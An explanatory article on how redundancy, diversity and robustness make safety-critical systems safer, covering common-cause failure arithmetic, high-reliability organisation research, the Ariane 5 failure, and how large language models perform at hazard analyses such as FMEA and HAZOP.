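# How AI is used to make safety-critical systems more robust and redundant

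## What redundancy and robustness mean in safety engineering

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signals, ventilators and power grid controls. Because any part of such a system may break, engineers add backups, keep the backups separate from one another, and leave margins for conditions nobody planned for. These methods are decades old and have worked well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

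Engineers now use artificial intelligence to make systems safer, for instance by searching a design for hazards, checking code or spotting a pump that is about to fail. They also build it into the systems themselves, as when a neural network recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car, and there its mistakes are a new source of danger. Judging either use takes some older terms from safety engineering and a little arithmetic, mostly to explain why backups help and why they sometimes all fail together.

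### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). A fault is a defect, an error is the incorrect internal state it causes, and a failure is incorrect service to users or other systems.

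Suppose a programmer types a wrong constant into flight-control software. For years nothing happens, because the aircraft never enters the narrow range of speeds in which the software uses that constant. The fault is dormant. Then one day the aircraft does enter that range, and the computer's memory holds a wrong airspeed, which is an error. If the computer then moves the elevator the wrong way, that is a failure. Many errors never get this far, and the aim of fault tolerance is to stop them on the way, for example by having a second computer check the first. (Aviation regulators use "error" differently, for a mistake by a crew member, mechanic or designer.)

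Safety also differs from reliability. A reactor that shuts down whenever a gauge flickers is unreliable because it keeps interrupting the electricity supply, but it may be very safe.

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something breaks. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of power drops the rods and stops the chain reaction. An airliner at cruising height has no harmless state to go to, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a part has failed. A reactor also needs some fail-operational systems, because its fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown and has to be cooled. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, points out that this kind of active protection depends heavily on electricity and other utilities, which makes it more vulnerable to a single event that disables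 everything at once.

### Redundancy, diversity and robustness

Redundancy means having more than one means of performing a function, so that the function survives the loss of one. For example, a twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for airliner systems from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, adds to this definition that the means must be *independent*.

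Diversity means making redundant parts different, so that they are less likely to fail together. A reactor designer might use both pressure and temperature to detect the same emergency, with instruments from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product line cannot disable all the instruments. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

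Robustness means keeping acceptable performance under disturbances, unusual inputs or damage. An autopilot is robust if it holds the aircraft steady in severe turbulence or when a broken sensor sends it false readings. The definition in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) also covers conditions nobody specified in advance, where machine learning tends to have trouble. A system can be redundant without being robust. Three identical airspeed probes are redundant, but if ice can block all three at once, the aircraft isn't robust to icing.

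### The arithmetic of backups

Take two cooling pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and let each have a probability p of failing when the plant needs it. The plant loses cooling only if both fail. If the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely, the two probabilities multiply:

P(both fail) = p × p = p²

If each pump fails once in a thousand demands (p = 0.001), the pair fails once in a million, so adding the second pump makes failure a thousand times less likely.

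A pump that fails usually just stops. A sensor or a computer can also give a wrong answer, and then two are not enough, because when two altimeters disagree nothing in their readings shows which one is right. With three, the system can go with the majority. This arrangement, two-out-of-three voting, fails when at least two of the three are wrong. There are three ways to pick a pair, and the chance that a given pair is wrong while the third instrument is right is p²(1 − p). The chance that all three are wrong is p³. Adding these up gives

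P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.001 this comes to about 0.000003, which is three times worse than the pair of pumps but more than 300 times better than a single instrument. Voting also reduces false alarms. If either of two sensors can shut a plant down, one false reading is enough to stop it, whereas a voting system needs two false readings at the same moment. Voting improves reliability only when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, and above that the majority is wrong more often than a single instrument.

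### When backups fail together

Both formulas assume independence, which the FAA warns may not exist in practice. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever the parts have in common that exposes them all to the root cause. In their example, two pressure sensors read the same pipe through the same small opening. If solids plug the opening (the root cause), both sensors fail because they share it (the coupling factor). Both would also fail if the same technician miscalibrated them. Other coupling factors include a shared design, software, procedure, or room.

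When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses the significance of a lapse at a reactor, the increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of that significance.

The most common way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model sorts the failures of each part into those that strike it alone and those that take out all the parts at once. The fraction that take out everything is β. A part that fails with probability p therefore fails from a shared cause with probability βp, and by itself with probability (1 − β)p. A pair is lost if the shared cause strikes, or if both parts happen to fail separately:

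P(pair fails) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Put in p = 0.001 and β = 0.1. The shared cause contributes 0.0001 and the separate failures contribute 0.00000081, so the pair fails about once in ten thousand demands. That is roughly 100 times worse than the 0.000001 that independence predicts, and the shared cause accounts for over 99% of it. Adding more parts barely helps:

| Arrangement, with p = 0.001 | If failures are independent | If β = 0.1 |
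|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two parts, either one enough | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| Three parts, two-out-of-three vote | 0.000003 | 0.000102 |
| Three parts, any one enough | 0.000000001 | 0.000100 |

Adding identical backups cannot reduce the probability of failure below βp. With β at 0.1, that limits the improvement over a single part to a factor of ten. Cutting β to 0.01, by separating the parts or making them different, lowers the pair's failure probability to about 0.000011. That is a ninefold reduction, which adding more identical pumps could not achieve.

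Safety equipment often sits idle, so a failure stays hidden until the next inspection. Rausand and Lundteigen model this with a failure rate of λ per hour and an inspection every τ hours. The average probability that a pair fails on demand is then about [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2, and for two-out-of-three voting it is about [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2. The shared-cause term, βλτ/2, is divided by two because a hidden failure lasts, on average, half the time between inspections. This term is the same in both formulas, so two-out-of-three voting does not reduce it, but inspecting twice as often halves it.

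The model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause disables every part, which is too pessimistic for a large group, where an event might disable only two parts of five. The value of β is also often a matter of judgement. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, provides a checklist of 37 questions that yields a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 0.1 in the example is therefore at the pessimistic end. Critics of the checklist find many of the questions ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. Software is even harder to model, because two computers running the same program share all its bugs, and even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

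The FAA deals with the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on manufacturers. Under its guidance, a "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Manufacturers therefore have to check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also have to consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and mistakes in specification, design or maintenance that could affect several channels at once.

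### How safe is safe enough

The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate for that use, and that threshold is higher for a military aircraft than for an airliner. For airliners, the FAA sets lower probability limits for failures that would do more harm. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition and once in a billion (10⁻⁹ per flight hour) for a "catastrophic" one, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

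A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation, but a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur somewhere in the fleet about once in 330 years, and each aircraft type has many such conditions.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Regulators later assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways, and divided the allowance equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA says it is not an accident-rate goal. A favourable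 calculation is also not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

IEC 61508 assigns safety functions one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one measure for functions that act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously.

| Level | Acts rarely: chance of failing when needed | Works continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous operation per dangerous failure |
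|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible SIL 1 system and fly-by-wire flight controls as a SIL 4 system, although aviation has its own scale. Judged by the numbers alone, the pair of pumps would exceed the SIL 4 requirement if the pumps were independent, but would just miss it with β at 0.1. Nobody can confirm failure rates this low by running a system and waiting for it to fail, which is one reason engineers rely so heavily on argument and analysis.

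### AI as a safeguard and AI as a hazard

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues observe that 99% accuracy, which is considered excellent in most AI work, falls several orders of magnitude short of the targets for the most critical systems. The comparison is inexact because accuracy measures the share of correct answers, while the targets limit dangerous failures per hour. Still, a classifier that is 99% accurate and makes one judgement a second will be wrong about 36 times an hour. Most of those mistakes may be harmless, but the classifier can't ensure that itself, so it needs a simple monitor, a trusted backup, or a person who can step in.

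The survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues separates AI inside the product, including AI that keeps learning while in use, from AI used to develop the product. A language model that helps an engineer list the ways a valve could stick is part of the development process, so its mistakes can do harm only if people accept a bad answer or stop looking for what the model left out. A neural network that steers a vehicle is part of the product, and its errors directly affect the controls.

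However, whether an AI component is a safeguard or a hazard can also depend on whether it replaces existing protections, not just on where it sits in the system. An AI monitor that detects worn bearings by sound is an extra safeguard as long as the old inspections continue. If the operator cancels those inspections because of the monitor, the monitor becomes safety-critical and missing a worn bearing becomes a dangerous failure. The HSE makes a similar point about ordinary control systems, noting that equipment with no official safety role can still fail in ways that increase how often the protection system is needed, and that engineers have to count those failures.

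In design, AI suggests possible hazards and searches simulations for the rare combinations of events that cause a crash. In software, it helps prove programs correct, repairs them, and writes alternative versions to run side by side. In monitoring, a learned model predicts a sensor's reading, and a gap between the predicted and actual readings reveals a fault. In recovery, AI helps return a damaged or disturbed system to a safe condition, or a trusted backup takes over from an AI controller that is heading toward an unsafe state.

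The fifth is human judgement, where AI acts as a second check on a radiologist or an operator. The HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to take the right action once in ten demands, and at best once in a hundred. If an AI check also missed one case in ten, independently of the operator, both would miss the same case only once in a hundred. But if half of the operator's misses and half of the AI's fall on the same difficult cases, β is 0.5, and both fail about once in nineteen.

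## What research on high-reliability organisations says about redundancy

Human operators can notice that something else has gone wrong and step in, which a spare pump cannot do, but they can also pay less attention because they know somebody else is checking. Calculations that treat an operator as one more part with a probability of failing leave out both effects. Since the 1980s, social scientists have disagreed about what these effects mean for redundancy. One group studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and credits much of their success to overlapping duties and constant cross-checks. Another group, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies and that extra safeguards can help cause them.

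### How aircraft carriers avoid accidents

The first group did its best-known work on the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and nobody knows every task needed to launch and land the aircraft safely.

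Their clearest example of redundancy is landing. An incoming aircraft catches a cable on the deck, and the crew must set four arresting-gear engines, which control the braking, for that aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings on the same communications channel for anything that departs from the routine. Because the teams work apart, they can all make the same mistake only if the control tower gives them the wrong setting, and the tower has its own checks.

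By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million engine settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced deck crew estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, or about one per million settings. That rate is excellent, but the Enterprise's record doesn't show that it was safer than average, because a ship with the average risk would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many mistakes the cross-checks caught.

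A ship has no room for a second crew, so most human redundancy comes from people who already have other jobs. Teams on the bridge normally work below capacity, so they can take over one another's tasks. Most officers know several jobs besides their own, and some people are "just watching" while others work. Authority is also more flexible than the ranks suggest. Any sailor on the flight deck, however junior, who sees a danger must halt flight operations without asking a superior, and will not be punished for being wrong. The newsletter APSF (2003), summarising the group's research, reports that in high-reliability organisations decisions move down to the lowest level that can carry them out.

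The group also studied commercial nuclear reactors, air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. The last two relied more on long training, careful selection and stable teams, and air traffic controllers leave a wide safety margin, for instance by keeping aircraft five miles apart. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists learning from near misses as a high-reliability practice, alongside redundancy and decentralised authority. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written guidelines on the carriers "the book of historical errors", because they mostly forbid things that have gone wrong before.

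The organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five principles, in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small lapses as possible signs of larger trouble.
- Reluctance to simplify: they resist the first convenient explanation for something odd.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers keep track of what front-line staff are actually doing.
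- Commitment to resilience: the organisation prepares to contain and recover from errors it failed to prevent.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

None of the five calls for spare equipment. They describe how people have to behave for a second check to be worth having.

These findings have limits. The researchers chose organisations that were already succeeding, so they could not tell whether less successful ones did the same things. They did see one useful contrast, when the Navy cut a carrier's training period by two weeks to save money and the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, adds that the original studies covered parts of organisations, which may not represent the whole. For example, the Enterprise had a good record on the flight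 deck but ran aground off San Diego, possibly in part because of a demanding exercise. In *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, Soule points out that the studies also left out the carriers' propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, where he worked, and he proposes adding to the five principles.

### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two features together make a technology prone to accidents that no organisation can reliably prevent. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to pause or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can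 carry on without a professor for a term. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed, probably after a test of the backup system two days earlier, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had been sent a signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. Cooling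 water poured out through the valve. Emergency pumps came on to replace it, but the operators cut them back because a gauge suggested that the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted.

Safety equipment was involved at almost every step. The relief valve and the backup pumps were there to protect the reactor, and the test that probably left the valves closed was meant to keep the backups reliable. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, which made it harder to find the important ones. Added safeguards add interactions because each one brings its own valves, sensors, maintenance and indicators, any of which can fail or mislead someone.

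Perrow also thought that managers of such plants face contradictory demands. People on the spot need to improvise because the plants are complex, but tight coupling requires central control and obedience to a plan. The carrier research partly answers this concern, since a junior sailor can stop flight operations despite the ship's strict hierarchy.

Three Mile Island also fits the high-reliability view better than Perrow's account suggests. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. An engineer at the manufacturer recognised the danger, but his warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. So the combination of failures was at least partly foreseeable, and the industry might have prevented the accident if it had been better at sharing reports of near misses.

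### Three ways a backup can backfire

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, which apply to backups in general.

The first is that an added part can itself cause a common-cause failure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, uses jet engines as an example in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. A further engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy the aircraft. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives a similar example with numbers. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in ten, that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft,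 and that any single engine is enough to fly on. Let n be the number of engines, p the probability that one fails, and q the fraction of failures that are explosions. The aircraft is lost if any engine explodes, or if they all stop without exploding:

P(aircraft lost) = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ + [p(1 − q)]ⁿ

The second column below uses John Downer's numbers. The third uses the same failure rate but adopts Sagan's assumption that 40% of engine failures disable the whole system.

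| Engines | Aircraft lost if 10% of failures are explosions | Aircraft lost if 40% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 15.1% |

In both columns two engines are safest, and in the third column three engines are worse than one. Real engines are far more reliable than this, but Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more. Adding a part can make things worse here, whereas in the beta-factor model it may not help much but can never do harm. Roughly, an extra engine is worth having only if it is more likely to save the aircraft after the others stop than to destroy it.

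Sagan's second reason is that people who know about each other may each do less, which he calls "social shirking". Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this is why more than a hundred reviewers missed the switches installed upside down on NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed. The reviewers might instead all have misread the same drawing. If one inspector working alone misses 10% of defects, two inspectors whose misses are independent will together miss fewer, unless shirking raises each one's miss rate above about 32% (the square root of 0.1). That margin shrinks quickly if they tend to miss the same defects.

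The third reason is that people take greater risks because they have a backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, the second in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the cold would make the first ring slower to seal. Thiokol's managers dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings and both failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead argues that NASA had gradually come to accept evidence of damage as normal and that managers followed its rules. Sagan replies that this doesn't explain why they didn't ask for more time, and quotes one manager as saying "we had faith in the secondary". Both explanations could be true, so the case doesn't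 show how much difference the backup made.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three ideas in a computer simulation of a site that keeps adding guards. Common-cause failure could make the site less secure, and shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not by itself cancel the benefit of the extra guards. The simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms and shows what effects they would have, so finding out whether they operate in practice would require measurements of real guards.

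Norman adds a fourth problem. Dedicated staff will bypass a safeguard that stops them getting their work done, for example by propping open a locked door.

### Why nobody can prove that backups are independent

Downer accepts that redundancy makes machines safer, but he doubts that engineers can know how much safer. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew through volcanic ash. The industry had left ash out of its calculation of the risk and considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines and landed safely.

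Testing backups together to count how often they fail at once takes too long, because joint failures are supposed to be extremely rare. If a pair fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of seeing no failure in N demands is about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% when Np is 3. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the pair fails less than once in a million demands therefore needs about three million demands in a row without a failure. Engineers calculate the joint failure rate because they cannot run tests that long, but only such tests could confirm the calculation's assumption that the backups fail independently.

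Downer notes that, in experiments, making backups different from one another increases safety, but by less than full independence would. He thinks design can't guarantee independence, because nobody can make two devices different in every respect. Engineers have to choose which differences matter, and they may choose wrongly. Teams with similar training often solve the same problem with similar designs. Even very different designs are based on the same assumptions about normal conditions, so a 20-pound swan will strain any engine designed to withstand 4-pound birds.

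Something also has to decide when to switch to the backup. If an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor detects this, cuts the fuel and adjusts the rudder. Adding a second supervisor would require another device to choose between the two, and so on without end, so at some point the aircraft depends on a single part or person. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the good engine instead of the failing one, and the aircraft crashed at Kegworth in England.

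Airliners are about as safe as regulators claim, although the argument seems to predict that they would be much less safe. Downer addresses this in a later book, *Rational Accidents*, where he treats jetliners as an exception. He attributes their safety to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous amount of flying, including the crashes. If he is right, calculation alone cannot justify the same trust in a new technology.

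### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up less than a minute after launch. The cause is unusually well documented because investigators recovered both failed units and reproduced the failure in simulation. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the official inquiry's findings.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its position in space and its movements. One was in use and the other was running in parallel, ready to take over at once. They had identical hardware and identical software, which engineers had carried over almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. The failure went as follows:

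1. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late, but on Ariane 5 it had no purpose.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so one number in the routine grew much larger than before.
3. The software tried to store this number in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767, which caused an error.
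4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit did so first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the sharp turn tore the rocket apart.

The second unit gave no protection against this fault, because any input that stopped one unit would stop the other. The shutdown rule was meant as a safeguard, and it made sense if a unit had broken at random, because the other would probably still be healthy. The inquiry traced the rule to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". As a result, the software switched off two working units. The inquiry recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate, and that engineers assume software is faulty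 until it is shown to be correct.

The programmers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, partly because they had to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the variable in question on Ariane 4. Nobody checked it against Ariane 5's planned flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the specification.

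Several layers of testing could have caught the mistake, but they depended on one another. The supplier did not simulate the new flight path because the specification didn't mention it. The team running the full-system simulations had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use simulated ones instead, partly because it expected the real units to have already passed their own tests. This resembles the shirking Sagan describes, although it came more from a formal division of labour than from laziness. Separately written software might have helped, since another team could have happened to protect the variable. But a team working from the same specification would have had the same shutdown rule and no information about the new flight path.

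### What evidence could settle the argument

The two schools disagree less than they appear to. Rochlin and colleagues write that Perrow's claim is as well grounded in experience as in theory, and they describe the aircraft carriers they studied as among a small group of exceptions. Perrow's side replies that the exceptions may be partly due to luck. Sagan found in a 1993 study of American nuclear forces that false indications from safety devices and backup systems had come close to starting nuclear wars, even though the forces' record looked good from the outside.

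Researchers can't settle this dispute by counting accidents. Perrow expects accidents to be rare, so a long safe record is consistent with his view, and high-reliability researchers can attribute an accident to the organisation having stopped following good practice. Records of smaller events would be more useful. If organisations logged every error that a second check caught and every incident that a safeguard started or made worse, researchers could compare the two. Managers could also plant known errors in material for review, give it to one checker or to several, and measure how many errors each person finds. The results would favour the high-reliability view if the extra checkers caught many more errors, and Sagan's if each person found far fewer when others were also checking.

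The extra guards at nuclear plants were a chance to collect such evidence. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, describes other ways extra security could backfire, such as making guards feel less valued as members of a team. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence of these effects at some American plants after 2001. Bunn points out that these arguments, like Sagan's, show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use. Showing that more guards bring no benefit would require comparing how well the plants resisted mock attacks before and after the increase.

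### Applying the theories to AI

Writers on AI have borrowed from both schools, so far mostly by analogy. The online article *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, by atg-abhishek, applies Perrow's two features to large language models. It describes the models as complex but, until recently, loosely coupled, because they had few connections to other systems. The coupling began to tighten when OpenAI let its models use plug-ins, which connect them to outside services. On this reasoning, a model becomes more dangerous when it can act on other systems without a person in between, even if it makes no more mistakes.

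*Engineering a safer world*, an essay based on a talk at a 2026 AI safety conference, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that a disaster never has a single root cause, so studying a model by itself is not enough. The researcher who wrote it had modelled the risk of losing control of AI at Britain's AI Security Institute. Ansell, writing from a high-reliability perspective in *The AI Two-Step*, suggests asking whether an AI system extends what people can do or merely replaces them. On an aircraft carrier, the people who can take over a job are those who know it from experience, so an AI that does the job alone may also leave fewer people able to take over. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, first published by The Conversation, recommends that AI companies learn from how airlines share safety data. This recommendation has the most direct support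 from past accidents, because the operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned about a similar earlier failure at Davis-Besse. None of these writers measures whether an AI safeguard makes a system safer.

### Questions to ask of an added safeguard

The research suggests three questions for anyone adding a safeguard, whether it is a valve, a second inspector or an AI monitor.

- Is it independent of what it is backing up? Two units can look separate and still share software, a specification, training, maintenance staff or a picture of normal conditions. Somebody should list what they share and say what evidence there is that they fail at different times.
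- Does it add interactions? This includes what the safeguard can switch off, what false signals it can send, and who or what decides between it and the main system. The risk it creates has to be smaller than the risk it removes.
- Does it change behaviour? People may check less carefully, run the system harder or cancel older protections because the safeguard exists, and they may bypass it if it slows them down. The relevant measurement is how well people and equipment perform together after it has been in use for a while, because a test of the safeguard alone will miss these effects.

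## Language models in hazard analysis and safety paperwork

Engineers can only protect a system against dangers they have thought of, so they begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a design could cause harm. Much of the work is filling in long tables. A large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text to write prose and code, can fill in such a table in minutes. Checking whether the rows are right is harder, and finding what is missing is harder still.

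### Three ways to look for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail and how each failure would affect the system. They usually score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a structured examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation. A team goes through the plant drawing section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to identify deviations from the intended process. For "no flow" in a given pipe, the team writes down possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and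 recommendations.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers map which people and computers give commands to which equipment, and ask how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing when it is needed, given when it is harmful, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. This analysis can reveal accidents in which no part breaks. In an Ariane 5 accident, for example, both guidance units shut down as their specification required.

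### An emergency pump, row by row

Take an emergency cooling pump with an electric motor. It normally runs on power from the grid, and if the grid fails, a transfer switch connects it to a diesel generator. Part of an FMEA for this system might look like this:

| Failure | Effect, which an LLM can draft | What somebody has to find out at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Pump does not start | This pump supplies no cooling water | Whether another pump can do the job, and how long the reactor can wait |
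| Grid power fails | The switch has to connect the generator | How often the local grid fails, and whether the same storm could flood the generator room |
| Generator does not start | None until the grid fails, then no power | When staff last tested it, and for how long it ran |
| Transfer switch sticks | The generator runs but the pump has no power | Whether staff test the switch with the pump running |

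An LLM can draft the first two columns because pumps and generators fail in much the same ways everywhere, and engineers have written extensively about those failures. The information for the third column comes from maintenance records, the people who run the plant and walking around it.

The scores also depend on the third column, difficulty of detection. Suppose a stuck transfer switch rates 9 for severity and 3 for frequency. If staff test the switch every month under full load, it might rate 2 for detection, for a product of 54. If nobody tests it, the rating might be 8 and the product 216. An LLM without the test records can only guess which rating is right. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, lists inconsistent scoring as a main limitation of LLMs in FMEA, although they speed up drafting and suggest failures to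 consider.

An FMEA also examines failures one at a time, which makes shared causes easy to miss. If each power supply fails once in 100 demands and the two are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But the cables from both supplies may run through the same duct, where one fire could destroy them. If a tenth of each supply's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the pump loses both supplies about once in 925 demands. An analysis that assumed independence would underestimate the probability of losing both by a factor of nearly eleven, even if every row of the FMEA table were correct.

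### How LLMs compare with experts

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same piping diagram and prompt, then compared the results with a HAZOP worksheet that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios they wrote were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, with 34.3 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would have been valid. Most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures rather than changes to equipment. Evidently a text can closely resemble a HAZOP without making sense for the plant, so similarity scores are a poor way to choose a tool.

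GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable in general. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on hazard analyses from the car industry. All 3,000 cases involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

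Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 at naming who was at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the particular scenario, where the best score was 0.2, and they often left out important details.

They also struggled to rate the risk. The car safety standard, ISO 26262, rates severity up to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) up to 4, and controllability up to 3, where 3 means drivers could hardly prevent the accident. Unless one of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the safety level. A total of 10 means level D (the strictest), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total means "QM", which calls for ordinary quality management and no special safety requirements.

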